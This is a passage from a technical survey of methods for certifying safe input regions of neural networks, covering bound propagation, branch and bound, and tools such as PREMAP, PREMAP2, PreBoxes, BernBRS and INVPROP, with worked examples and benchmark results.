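If both slopes are 1, this gives x₁ ≤ 0.5, the region found earlier by extrapolating from the gradient at (0.4, 0). Slopes of 1 and 0 give x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and slopes of 0 and 1 give x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. Together, these three inequalities describe the weakest precondition exactly. But they come from upper bounds, so they don't prove that the region is safe.

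Other networks can also give an empty or nearly empty region. Zhang and colleagues found that their inner approximations were often empty early in the computation. Starting from a smaller box can make the bounds much tighter. In the small square around (0.2, 0.4) checked earlier, neither ReLU is unstable, so the bound is exact and certifies the whole square. The next section covers how to split a large box into pieces with tighter bounds.

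### Choosing the slopes

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so a program can search for the slopes that certify the largest region. It can use gradient ascent, resetting any slope that falls below 0 to 0 and any that rises above 1 to 1 after each step. If the search stops early or settles on poor slopes, the region is smaller than it could be but still guaranteed safe.

Consider a network that adds the two ReLUs instead of subtracting them: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, again with the postcondition y ≥ 0. Both coefficients are now positive, so the lower bound uses the lower lines. About 2.06 of the square's 4 units are safe. If both ReLUs have the same slope, the results are:

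| Slope α | Lower bound on y | Certified area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | x₁ − 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2x₁ − 0.5 | 1.5 |

Raising the slopes from 0.5 to 1 increases the coverage from 48% to 73%.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for slopes that raise the minimum of the lower bound over the box, which is what a forward check needs. For this network, that objective leads to a slope of 0, because the bound −0.5 matches the true minimum of y, and the result would certify nothing. *PREMAP* (Zhang and colleagues) instead searches for slopes that maximize the volume of the certified region. It estimates this volume by sampling points from the box and giving each a smooth score for whether it falls inside the region, so that the estimate has a useful gradient. Sampling error can lead to worse slopes, but it can't make the region unsound.

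Slope optimization can't help the original example network. Its lower bound, −1 − x₁, uses only the upper lines, so it doesn't depend on α. The upper lines are already the best available and the intervals are exact, so only considering the ReLUs together or splitting the problem can improve the bound.

In deeper networks, the slopes also affect the intervals of later neurons, and narrower intervals bring the upper lines closer to the ReLU. For fixed intervals, the best slopes can only match the output bound from a linear program that uses the lines h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line for every ReLU at once. But gradient ascent can improve the intervals along with the slopes, and in an experiment by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, it soon gave a tighter bound than the linear program built on the original intervals. They report that the optimization can also be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear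 program, because it runs on a GPU.

The search may make some hidden intervals wider if that improves the output bound, and wider intervals can make more neurons unstable. LeCates and Wu prevent this in their tool, Luna, by keeping the tightest limits found so far for each neuron. This is sound because each limit holds for the whole box.

### Origins and current tools

Several research groups developed versions of this method independently. Wong and Kolter expressed the worst output of the approximated network as a linear program, then showed that a backward pass can compute a valid lower bound on the program's optimal value without solving it. They set α to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, and used the bounds in training. The resulting MNIST classifier had a provable test error below 5.8% when each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

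Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in 2018. It lets the two lines have different slopes and handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid. For a ReLU, it sets α to 1 if u is at least −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the ReLU and its lower line. On large networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this increased the certified radius by 19% to 26% over an earlier method that used parallel lines. Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019, and LeCates and Wu treat its analysis as equivalent to CROWN's.

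These early programs worked only for particular kinds of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues then released auto_LiRPA, a library that automatically derives the backward pass from a network's code, much as machine learning software does for gradients. It now computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which LeCates and Wu name as the top two verifiers in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools. Luna implements the same method in C++. When both ran on CPUs, Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA on all 11 sets of problems tested from the 2025 competition. Its average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two.

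These general tools can bound more than the network itself. Li and colleagues show how to give α,β-CROWN both a controller and the equations of the system it controls, so that a postcondition can refer to the system's next state instead of the controller's output. α,β-CROWN can also return the linear bounds, from which an engineer can obtain a guaranteed region. PREMAP and PREMAP2 build on the CROWN tools to compute such regions directly, choosing the slopes to make the regions' volume large.

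## Splitting the problem to recover more of the safe region

Linear bounds certified almost none of the example network's safe inputs, because both of its ReLUs were unstable and the upper line for each was too high. On a smaller set of inputs, the ReLU intervals are narrower and the lines fit better. *Branch and bound* therefore cuts the box into pieces, bounds the network separately on each piece, and cuts again where the bounds are still too loose.

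### Branch and bound for regions

To find a region of safe inputs, a program repeats four steps:

1. Compute linear lower bounds on the margins for each new piece, and certify the inputs in the piece where every bound is at least zero.
2. Choose the piece with the largest gap, meaning the volume of its safe inputs minus the volume certified so far.
3. Cut that piece in two, either at a value of one input or by the sign of one neuron's input.
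4. Bound the two halves, and replace the old certified part with the new ones.

The answer is the union of the certified parts. Each part contains only safe inputs, so the union does too, no matter when the run stops.

The exact gap is unknown, so programs estimate it by running the network on random inputs from the piece and counting those that are safe but not yet certified. A bad estimate can lead to an unhelpful cut, but it can't make the region unsound. A cut usually enlarges the certified part, although Zhang and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed.

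Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also use branch and bound, but they use it to raise the worst bound over the whole box and can stop at the first unsafe input. A program that computes a region continues after finding an unsafe input. If a piece contains only unsafe inputs, its gap is zero, so the program skips it and works on other pieces.

### Cutting up the example network

The example network is y = 1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), where a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the postcondition is y ≥ 0. The safe region has an area of 2.75. On the whole square, the lower bound is −1 − x₁, which certifies an area of zero.

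Suppose we cut the square at x₁ = 0. On the left half, a and b both range over [−2, 1], so the upper line for each ReLU is (z + 2)/3 instead of z/2 + 1. The bound becomes

y ≥ 1 − (a + 2)/3 − (b + 2)/3 = −(1 + 2x₁)/3

This bound is at least zero when x₁ ≤ −0.5, which certifies an area of 1. On the right half, the bound is −(1 + 4x₁)/3, which is negative throughout. One cut raises the coverage from 0 to 36%.

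We could instead split by the sign of a. Where a ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly 0 and only the second needs a bounding line, so y ≥ 1 − (b/2 + 1) = −b/2. This certifies every input in the piece with b ≤ 0, an area of 1. Where a > 0, the first ReLU outputs a, so y ≥ −a − b/2, which certifies a triangle with an area of 1/3. Together, the two pieces certify an area of 4/3, or 48% of the safe inputs.

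Always cutting the piece with the largest gap gives these results:

| Cuts | Certified area, cutting on inputs | Certified area, cutting on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 (36%) | 1.33 (48%) |
| 2 | 2 (73%) | 2.08 (76%) |
| 3 | 2.33 (85%) | 2.75 (100%) |

After the cut at x₁ = 0, the left half has 2 units of safe inputs, of which 1 is certified. The right half has 0.75 units, none of which is certified. The left half has more safe inputs left to certify, so the next cut divides it at x₂ = 0. Each resulting quarter has only one unstable ReLU, and the bounds certify both quarters completely.

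Three cuts on neurons produce the four on/off patterns of the exact method, so nothing is left to approximate. Cuts on inputs always miss some of the safe region, because the second ReLU switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which runs through the region's corner at (0.5, 0.5). However small the boxes are, at least one contains both that corner and a stretch of the diagonal.

### Cuts on deeper neurons

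Both ReLUs in the example are in the first layer, so a condition such as a ≤ 0 is a linear inequality in the inputs. For a neuron in a later layer, the boundary between on and off bends wherever an earlier ReLU switches. Suppose a second layer contained a neuron with input c = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 0.5. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) both turn it on, but their midpoint (0, 0) turns it off. The piece with c > 0 is therefore not convex, so it is not a polytope.

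One option is to store the condition c > 0 as it is. The region is then partly described by the network's activations, so testing an input requires running the network up to that layer. PREMAP instead replaces the condition with linear bounds on c. An input belongs to the "on" piece if the lower bound is at least zero, and to the "off" piece if the upper bound is at most zero. The resulting pieces are polytopes, but they leave out the strip of inputs where the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive.

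Zhang and colleagues add that any plane between the two bounds can separate the polytopes. Such a plane keeps them from overlapping but doesn't guarantee soundness, because an input on its "on" side may have c < 0. For that input, ReLU(c) = c is false, and the bound built on it may be too high.

### How PREMAP chooses its cuts

PREMAP chooses its cuts on inputs with the same smooth estimate of the certified volume that it uses to choose the slopes of its lines. If g₁, …, g_K are the linear lower bounds on the K margins in a piece, PREMAP gives each sampled input x the score

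σ(min(g₁(x), …, g_K(x))), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and adds up the scores, using a smooth version of the minimum when it optimizes slopes. An input just outside the certified part scores slightly below 0.5, so moving a bound toward it raises the total.

To cut a piece on an input, PREMAP tries halving it along each input, bounds both halves, and keeps the cut with the highest total score. On three control tasks, this needed on average 44% fewer polytopes and 51% less time than choosing the cut by estimated volume alone. Early in a run, the certified parts are often empty after every possible cut, so their volume doesn't show which cut is best.

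When PREMAP splits on a neuron, it picks the one that divides the samples most evenly. In the "off" piece, where the neuron's input z is at most zero, PREMAP may also add a term βz with β ≥ 0 to the lower bound. The bound stays valid because this term is never positive there. Adding it can still raise the final bound, because it changes the coefficients and therefore how much error the lines in earlier layers contribute.

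Zhang and colleagues tested the extra term on an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.09, coverage was 17% without the term and 75% with it. The term helped less when an attacker could set every pixel in a patch to any value. For a 4 × 4 patch in the center of the image, it raised coverage from 38% to 43%.

On small networks, PREMAP takes far less time than the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret. For the parking network, the exact method took about 53 minutes per region and produced 13 polytopes on average. PREMAP covered 95% of these regions with four polytopes in about a second. For a set of collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons each, the exact method took 106 minutes and produced 131 polytopes, while PREMAP covered 91% with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds.

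A safe region can also be informative when a verifier can't decide whether the whole box is safe. On one MNIST box, with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after more than four minutes. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that contained every sampled input. This doesn't prove that the whole box is safe, because the polytopes may leave out a part so small that no sample fell in it.

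### Cutting on inputs or on neurons

Cutting on neurons worked better in the example, but cutting on inputs often works better when a network has few of them, since one input cut can make many neurons stable at once. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, with four inputs and 128 ReLUs, PREMAP reached 75% coverage of a small box with three polytopes when it cut on inputs and 106 when it cut on neurons. A spacecraft landing task needed 36 polytopes with input cuts and 134 with neuron cuts, but the input cuts took longer (35 seconds against 14) because PREMAP has to try every input before each cut.

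This search becomes impractical for images. A 784-pixel image requires 784 trial cuts at every step, and Zhang and colleagues note that the data for these trials can exceed a graphics card's memory. Halving each pixel's range once would also produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. For images, they therefore cut on neurons instead of pixels.

### PREMAP2

Björklund and colleagues made cuts on neurons more effective by changing how PREMAP chooses the neuron. An even division of the samples doesn't show whether the cut will improve the bounds. Their version, PREMAP2, estimates how much error each neuron's lines cause. One of its scores is the distance between the upper line and the ReLU at z = 0, which is

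−l·u / (u − l)

for a neuron whose input ranges over [l, u]. In the example, this distance is 1 for both ReLUs. Three other scores multiply an estimate of the neuron's error by its coefficient in the output bound, so a badly approximated neuron with little effect on the output gets a low priority. They chose the weights of the four scores by trying many combinations on the same kinds of task that they later used to compare the tools, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

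PREMAP2 also draws more samples whenever a piece has too few. PREMAP draws them only once, and each cut divides them, so after ten even cuts a piece has about a thousandth of the original number. If random inputs from the whole box rarely land in the piece, PREMAP2 starts from an input already inside, picks a random direction, and moves to a random point along that line within the piece. Several such moves give a nearly independent sample.

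After each cut, PREMAP2 uses the new condition to narrow the intervals of earlier neurons and of the inputs. Suppose a neuron receives z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. In the piece with z ≥ 0, x₁ must be at least 0.5 because x₂ is at most 1, and likewise x₂ must be at least 0.5. For deeper neurons, PREMAP2 does this calculation with the linear bounds on z. It then uses the narrower intervals to recompute those of later layers.

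Finally, PREMAP2 avoids some of the slow optimization. If no sample in a piece is safe, it drops the piece. If several neurons each have the same sign on all samples, it fixes those signs at once. Skipping the opposite signs may lose some safe inputs but can't add unsafe ones, because the sign conditions remain part of the region. In tests with each change switched off in turn, the new choice of neuron helped most, followed by these shortcuts. Narrowing the earlier intervals had only a small effect because the narrowing itself takes time.

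### Results for PREMAP2

Björklund and colleagues gave each tool ten minutes per task on four CPU cores and one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They ran the control tasks on the CPU alone because those networks are too small to benefit from the card. They also made both tools cut only on neurons. On the cart-and-pole task, coverage rose from 27% with PREMAP to 78% with PREMAP2, which took 16 cuts instead of more than 4,600.

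Much of this difference comes from forcing PREMAP to cut on neurons. Zhang and colleagues had already run it on the same three boxes with cuts on inputs:

| Task | PREMAP, cuts on inputs | PREMAP, cuts on neurons | PREMAP2, cuts on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 76% in 31 s | 27% in 600 s | 78% in 21 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 75% in 48 s | 49% in 600 s | 75% in 30 s |
| Aircraft formation | 75% in 183 s | 0% in 600 s | 47% in 596 s |

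The target was 75% in every case. The times for cuts on inputs come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Still, PREMAP2 was at best slightly faster than PREMAP with cuts on inputs, and it did clearly worse on the aircraft task, which has the largest of the three networks, with 512 ReLUs.

PREMAP2's main advantage is on images, where splitting on inputs is impractical. The main test used 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs. An attacker may replace a rectangular patch with any colors, and the postcondition is that the network still recognizes the sign. The patches ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, or 1% to 4% of the image. Each pixel has three color values, so 27 to 108 inputs were free to vary. One network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The other had three convolutional layers, with 28,800 ReLUs in the first.

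A run counted as complete if the certified region reached 90% coverage within ten minutes. On the hard tasks, where at least one tool had to make a cut, the share of complete runs rose from 32% to 79% for the fully connected network and from 30% to 68% for the convolutional one. Average coverage rose from 37% to 84% for the fully connected network and from 31% to 69% for the convolutional one.

Most patches don't change the network's answer, so the true safe region usually fills nearly the whole box. Random sampling would show this within seconds. PREMAP2 also proves that most of the box is safe, but the remaining part may contain the few patches that do change the answer. Patches near the center of the image took longer to analyze than those near the edge, because the sign is in the center.

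The patch doesn't have to be rectangular. In one test, Björklund and colleagues modeled a sunbeam on a stop sign as a triangle of pixels that could take any brightness from their original value up to white. PREMAP2 certified nothing at first, then coverage rose quickly, then more slowly as the pieces became small. Stopping such a run too early may give an empty region even if most of the box is safe.

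### Boxes as pieces: ProbSpec and PreBoxes

ProbSpec, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter published in 2025, splits only on inputs, so each piece is a box. In the comparison by Björklund and colleagues, it completed 4% of the hard traffic-sign tasks for the fully connected network and 5% for the convolutional one. A 6 × 6 patch has 108 free inputs, so even halving each of them once would give 2¹⁰⁸ boxes.

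Cutting only on inputs can also be slow on small networks. One network with five inputs and 15 hidden neurons predicted whether people have a high income. After ten minutes, ProbSpec had established that the network predicts a high income for between 46% and 55% of women. PREMAP2 found a narrower range, 51% to 53%, in about 36 seconds. However, PREMAP2's figures varied with its random samples, while ProbSpec's were the same in every run.

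PreBoxes, from *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also works with boxes, but it guesses which ones are safe before it calls a verifier. It first adds layers to the network that turn the postcondition into a single margin, even if the postcondition mixes "and" with "or". It then divides the domain into a grid of small boxes and runs the network on points spread over the boundary of each one. It sets aside any box with an unsafe point, since that box can't be a precondition. To reduce the number of verifier calls, it merges neighboring boxes without unsafe points into larger ones. It then sends these to the verifier, α,β-CROWN, starting with the largest.

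Boxes that pass become part of the answer. The verifier rejects a box that has a safe boundary but an unsafe pocket inside. PreBoxes samples inputs from each rejected box and, if enough of them are safe, cuts up the box in the next round. If the verifier has found an unsafe input, PreBoxes cuts around it, because other unsafe inputs are often nearby.

Boxes are easy to read and quick to check, but they fit slanted boundaries badly. In the example, the left half of the square is a safe box with an area of 2, and no safe box is larger, so a single box covers at most 73% of the weakest precondition. Adding the box with x₁ between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5 raises the coverage to 91%, but filling in the area along the slanted edges would take ever smaller boxes.

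The grid also limits PreBoxes to a few input variables, since dividing each into four parts gives 1,024 boxes for five variables and over a million for ten. Within that limit, PreBoxes works on many kinds of network, because it only needs to run the network and call a verifier. Liu and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu with all five inputs free to vary, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method fixed three of them. Liu and colleagues also applied it to sigmoid networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return.

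### BernBRS: inner and outer regions together

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses a different kind of network to make the bounds easier to compute and improve. Each activation is a polynomial with its own learned coefficients, written in the *Bernstein form*. On an interval, the value of such a polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. For example, 2z(1 − z) on [0, 1] has the coefficients 0, 1 and 0, so it lies between 0 and 1, although its true maximum is 0.5. Splitting the interval in half gives the coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the left and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the right, so a single cut makes the bound exact.

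BernBRS bounds each activation between two parallel lines. Carrying these lines back to the input gives both a lower and an upper bound on each margin, so a single run computes an inner and an outer approximation. The two bounds differ only by a constant, equal to the sum over all neurons of the distance between a neuron's lines multiplied by the size of its coefficient. In the ReLU example, parallel lines would give −1 − x₁ ≤ y ≤ 1 − x₁, and each ReLU would contribute 1 to the difference of 2.

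These contributions can be used to choose where to cut. Halving a neuron's interval reduces the distance between its lines to about a quarter, so it should remove about three quarters of that neuron's contribution. Halving an input's range narrows the intervals of many neurons a little. BernBRS estimates the total reduction from each possible cut and makes the cut with the largest. It tends to cut inputs in networks with few inputs and neurons in networks with many inputs, so nobody has to choose between the two in advance.

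Before cutting, BernBRS *contracts* each piece by removing inputs that can't meet the postcondition. It works backward from the output one layer at a time. For each neuron, it assumes the most favorable values for the others and works out which outputs are still possible. If the activation only rises or only falls on the interval, BernBRS inverts it to narrow the neuron's input too. Albool and Shoukry prove that contraction never removes an input that meets the postcondition. The remaining inputs satisfy only a necessary condition, so BernBRS still needs the linear bounds to show which of them are safe.

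The same steps work for the example network, where the postcondition requires ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 1. Neither term can be negative, so each is at most 1, and so a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1. The intervals shrink from [−2, 2] to [−2, 1], and the bound becomes −(1 + 2x₁)/3, as it was on the left half of the square. Contraction therefore raises the coverage from 0 to 36% without a cut.

### Joint splits for images

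Halving one neuron's interval is inefficient when a network has thousands of inputs. The neuron reaches an end of its interval only if every input takes the extreme value that pushes it toward that end. For random inputs, the pushes mostly cancel, so nearly all of the neuron's values fall in a narrow band. With 3,072 inputs (a 32 × 32 color image) and typical random weights, a band of four standard deviations on each side of the mean takes up about 5% of a first-layer neuron's interval. A cut in the middle only halves the interval and may put almost all the volume on one side.

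BernBRS instead restricts the neuron to the narrow band and puts the two tails into separate pieces. It does this for many neurons at once by making the first neuron's tails two pieces, cutting the second neuron's tails from what is left, and so on. This produces at most 2p + 1 pieces for p neurons, whereas cutting each neuron's interval into three independently would produce 3ᵖ. If the values follow a normal distribution, each tail contains only about 0.003% of the volume, so leaving it uncertified hardly affects coverage.

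But it may matter more to an attacker. Changing every pixel by the maximum amount produces a corner of the box, and such corners can lie in the tails. A certified region with high coverage may still exclude the inputs an attacker would choose.

Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on classifiers for MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with about 92,000 to 2.3 million parameters. Each box allowed every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount. The condition required the correct label's margin to exceed its median over the box, so about half of each box satisfied it. This condition tests the method on a set with a large boundary, but it isn't a practical safety condition.

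They trained each network in two ways. The *well-conditioned* networks had limits on how unevenly the matrices between hidden layers could stretch their inputs, and on the slopes of the activations. The *certified-training* networks learned to keep their interval bounds small. For networks with four hidden layers and changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel, the average coverage over three images was:

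| Images | Neurons per layer | Parameters | Well-conditioned | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.11 million | 63% | 70% |
| MNIST | 500 | 1.17 million | 48% | 14% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 0.35 million | 43% | 16% |
| Traffic signs | 500 | 2.33 million | 37% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.34 million | 65% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2.31 million | 48% | 2% |

The best result in any test was 85%, for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and changes of up to 0.02. No run took longer than three minutes on an Nvidia A30 graphics card.

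Two networks of the same size can thus have very different coverage, depending on how they were trained. For the largest certified-training networks, the outer approximation also covered nearly the whole box, so BernBRS left nearly every input undecided. The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about useful classifiers, because those networks had accuracy as low as 48%.

For comparison, Albool and Shoukry ran CROWN bounds with cuts on inputs for about the same time. This method certified nothing in any of the 108 runs, although it typically made about ten times as many cuts. Albool and Shoukry didn't compare BernBRS with PREMAP, which is designed for ReLU networks, so these results don't show which of the two recovers more of the safe region.

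Another test combined a controller for a simulated running robot with a linear model of the robot's motion. Over 20 time steps, the two formed a 40-layer network with 17 inputs. BernBRS computed which starting states lead to a fall and which don't, and 99.6% of its cuts were on inputs. A further test used a Bernstein network trained to imitate the last part of TinyBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. BernBRS let the 312 numbers that represent one word vary within a box. It proved that 6,320 of the 6,321 words that fell in such boxes leave the imitation's answer unchanged. TinyBERT's own answer stayed the same for all 6,321, but the proof covers only the imitation, just as the robot result covers only the linear model.

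### What each method needs and returns

| Tool | Networks | Cuts on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | ReLU | Inputs or neuron signs, chosen in advance | Polytopes, inner or outer |
| PREMAP2 | ReLU, including convolutional | Mainly neuron signs | Linear inequalities and neuron signs, inner or outer |
| ProbSpec | ReLU in the tests above | Inputs | Inner and outer in one run |
| PreBoxes | Any that its verifier accepts | Inputs | Boxes, inner only |
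| BernBRS | Bernstein activations | Inputs or neuron intervals | Linear inequalities and neuron intervals, inner and outer in one run |

Safe regions expressed as boxes or polytopes suit the planning and sensor-error checks described earlier. If the region depends on the signs or intervals of deeper neurons, a monitor can still test a single input by running the network, but testing the corners of a range of sensor errors no longer shows that the whole range is safe.

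BernBRS turns some of its pieces back into polytopes. When the bounds certify a whole piece, it repeats the calculation without the conditions on deeper neurons. If the bounds still certify everything, it can drop those conditions, and the piece becomes a polytope at least as large as before. Otherwise it must keep them, because dropping them could let in unsafe inputs. An outer approximation may include unsafe inputs, so BernBRS can always drop the deeper conditions there and store the result as polytopes.

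## Bounding the unsafe inputs and keeping the rest

PREMAP and the other tools in the last section certify safe inputs directly. Another method is to find a region that contains every input leading to an unsafe output and remove it from the domain. The remaining inputs are guaranteed to be safe. When computing this region, one can assume that the output is unsafe, which narrows the bounds inside the network. A direct proof of safety lacks this advantage, because assuming that the output is safe would be circular.

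### Which inputs to enclose

Suppose a region E contains every input with an unsafe output, and perhaps some safe inputs too. Removing E from the domain X leaves only safe inputs, so

X \ E ⊆ wp(f, Y)

Removing an outer approximation of the unsafe inputs leaves an inner approximation of the weakest precondition, as in the interpolation method of Dathathri and colleagues.

Much of the literature describes these tools as over-approximating a preimage without specifying which set of outputs to use, so it is easy to enclose the wrong set of inputs. Applying such a tool to the safe outputs gives an outer approximation of the weakest precondition, so belonging to the region is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The region x₁ ≤ 0.5, found earlier from a gradient, is such an outer approximation for the example network y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with postcondition y ≥ 0.

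The outputs that count as unsafe depend on the question. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier with two ordinary classes and a third output for unfamiliar inputs, then enclosed all the inputs the classifier treats as familiar. The classifier is guaranteed to report any input outside the enclosure as unfamiliar, which is useful if the worry is misplaced confidence far from the training data. It may also report inputs inside the enclosure as unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show that it accepts any particular familiar input.

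INVPROP, introduced by Kotha and colleagues, encloses the inputs whose outputs satisfy all of the linear inequalities in a list. A collision with an obstacle can be described this way, because the position is then within all of the obstacle's limits. But if y₁ must be the highest of a classifier's four scores, an input is unsafe when any of the other three is higher, so one runs INVPROP separately for each of these violations and removes all three enclosures.

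### How INVPROP uses the output constraint

INVPROP encloses the unsafe inputs using half-spaces. For a direction c, let m be the smallest value of c·x among the unsafe inputs. Every unsafe input then lies in the half-space c·x ≥ m, and intersecting these half-spaces for several directions gives a polytope that contains all the unsafe inputs. A lower bound on m is enough, since it also gives a valid but looser half-space.

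Kotha and colleagues get to this bound in three steps:

1. They write the problem exactly as a *mixed-integer linear program*. It consists of linear constraints for the layers, an on/off variable for each ReLU, and the constraint that the output is unsafe. Solving it is NP-hard.
2. They drop the on/off variables and let each unstable ReLU take any value allowed by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line from bound propagation. This leaves an ordinary linear program, whose minimum can only be lower.
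3. They avoid solving that program by computing a lower bound from its *dual*, a second optimization problem in which every valid choice of variables gives a lower bound on the first.

The new variable in the dual is a multiplier γ for the output constraint. Suppose "unsafe" means y ≤ 0, and take any γ ≥ 0. For an unsafe input, γy is at most zero, so

c·x ≥ c·x + γy

The right-hand side is an ordinary function of the input, so bound propagation can find a lower bound on it over the whole box. This is also a lower bound on c·x for the unsafe inputs. INVPROP uses gradient ascent to search for the γ and the ReLU slopes α that give the highest bound.

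The backward pass starts with γ as the coefficient on the output, carries it back through the layers as usual, and adds c at the input. To bound a hidden neuron instead, the pass adds that neuron's coefficient at its layer, so the output constraint can narrow the interval of any neuron. With γ = 0, the output constraint has no effect and the result is the ordinary bound.

Take the left half of the example's domain, where x₁ runs from −1 to 0. The last section found the lower bound y ≥ −(1 + 2x₁)/3 there. To find how far left the unsafe inputs can reach, minimize x₁:

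x₁ ≥ x₁ + γy ≥ x₁ − γ(1 + 2x₁)/3

| γ | Lowest value of the right-hand side |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.67 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 |

The best choice is γ = 1.5, which cancels x₁ from the right-hand side and leaves −0.5. Every unsafe input in the left half therefore has x₁ ≥ −0.5, so inputs with x₁ < −0.5 are safe.

### Tightening the bounds repeatedly

So far, this method has certified the same inputs as the direct method. It differs in the next round, where the new bounds have to hold only between x₁ = −0.5 and x₁ = 0, because any unsafe inputs must lie there.

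Suppose earlier rounds have shown that x₁ ≥ −s for every unsafe input in the left half. The inputs of both ReLUs then range over [−1 − s, 1], and their upper lines are (z + 1 + s)/(2 + s). Substituting both lines gives

y ≥ −(2x₁ + s)/(2 + s)

An unsafe output requires the right-hand side to be at most zero, so x₁ ≥ −s/2. Each round halves the distance:

| Round | Unsafe inputs satisfy | Certified area | Coverage |
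|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≥ −0.5 | 1 | 36% |
| 2 | x₁ ≥ −0.25 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 3 | x₁ ≥ −0.125 | 1.75 | 64% |
| Limit | x₁ ≥ 0 | 2 | 73% |

Repetition doesn't help on the whole square. The first bound there, y ≥ −1 − x₁, gives x₁ ≥ −1, which is already the edge of the domain, so the second round starts with the same intervals as the first. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 allows repetition to narrow the intervals.

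More rounds can't raise the coverage above 73%, because the enclosure is convex. The inputs (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1) are both unsafe, and so are the two right-hand corners of the square. Any convex region that contains all the unsafe inputs must therefore include almost the whole right half, with its 0.75 units of safe inputs. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0 and enclosing the unsafe inputs of each quarter separately raises the coverage to 85%. Repeated tightening reaches this coverage with two cuts on inputs instead of the three needed in the last section.

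Ordinary bound propagation can compute the intervals in order, since each layer's interval depends only on the layers before it. With an output constraint on a deeper network, narrowing a late layer's interval can narrow an earlier one, which can then narrow the late one again. INVPROP therefore goes through the layers from last to first and repeats until the bounds stop improving.

Kotha and colleagues give a small example in which neither the input bounds nor the output bounds are enough alone. The input x lies in [−2, 2], two hidden neurons receive x and x + 1, and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1). The task is to find the inputs that give an output between 1 and 1.02. The input bounds place the first neuron's value before the ReLU in [−2, 2], and the output bounds show only that this value is at most 1.02. But if x were negative, the output would be below 1, and if x is not negative,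 the output is 2x + 1, so x must lie between 0 and 0.01.

### Results on classifiers and the cost of tightening

For the classifier with an output for unfamiliar inputs, the familiar inputs form a nonconvex set in the plane, so any single convex enclosure must include points outside that set. Solving the exact integer program for 40 directions took 26 minutes and gave an enclosure 1.47 times the size of the true set. INVPROP took four seconds, but its enclosure was 4.39 times the size. With the plane divided into four quadrants, INVPROP reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds, a tighter result than the exact program's single convex region.

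Output constraints can also speed up ordinary verification. To prove that a box contains only safe inputs, we assume it contains an unsafe input and use that assumption to tighten the bounds. If the bounds become contradictory, the box contains no unsafe input. Kotha and colleagues added this to the verifier α,β-CROWN and tested four MNIST networks on 50 images each. The number of images proven robust rose from 149 to 154 out of 200. An earlier tool that used output constraints with a linear programming solver proved 133. It took between 13 minutes and two and a half hours per image on average, compared with less than 10 seconds for INVPROP.

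The largest test was an object detector with about 167,000 neurons. Kotha and colleagues set aside 348 of the 464 test cases because α,β-CROWN solved them within seconds. Of the 116 hard cases left, α,β-CROWN verified 48 within five minutes per case, and INVPROP verified 6 more. The gain was modest, and more than half of the hard cases remained unsolved, but INVPROP was able to run on a network of this size.

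They tightened the bounds for only the last two hidden layers of the detector, because tightening them for every layer takes too long. Computing each layer's bounds requires a pass through the network, including the layers after it, so the time per round grows with the square of the depth. If a verifier keeps the hidden intervals fixed and improves only the output bound, the time grows linearly with depth.

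*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same information with less computation. During branch and bound, verifiers normally use the linear bound for each piece only to decide whether the whole piece is safe. Clip-and-Verify removes the part of the piece where the bound proves safety and shrinks the box around what is left. For each input, a short formula gives the new limit by setting all the other inputs to the values that make an unsafe output easiest to reach. The rounds in the example above do this. BernBRS contracts its pieces in a similar way, though Albool and Shoukry use it to remove inputs that can't be safe.

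After shrinking the box, Clip-and-Verify evaluates the hidden neurons' old linear bounds, which are still valid, over the smaller box instead of running new backward passes. For a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per piece instead of 10. A slower version also uses the constraints to tighten the bounds of selected neurons one by one.

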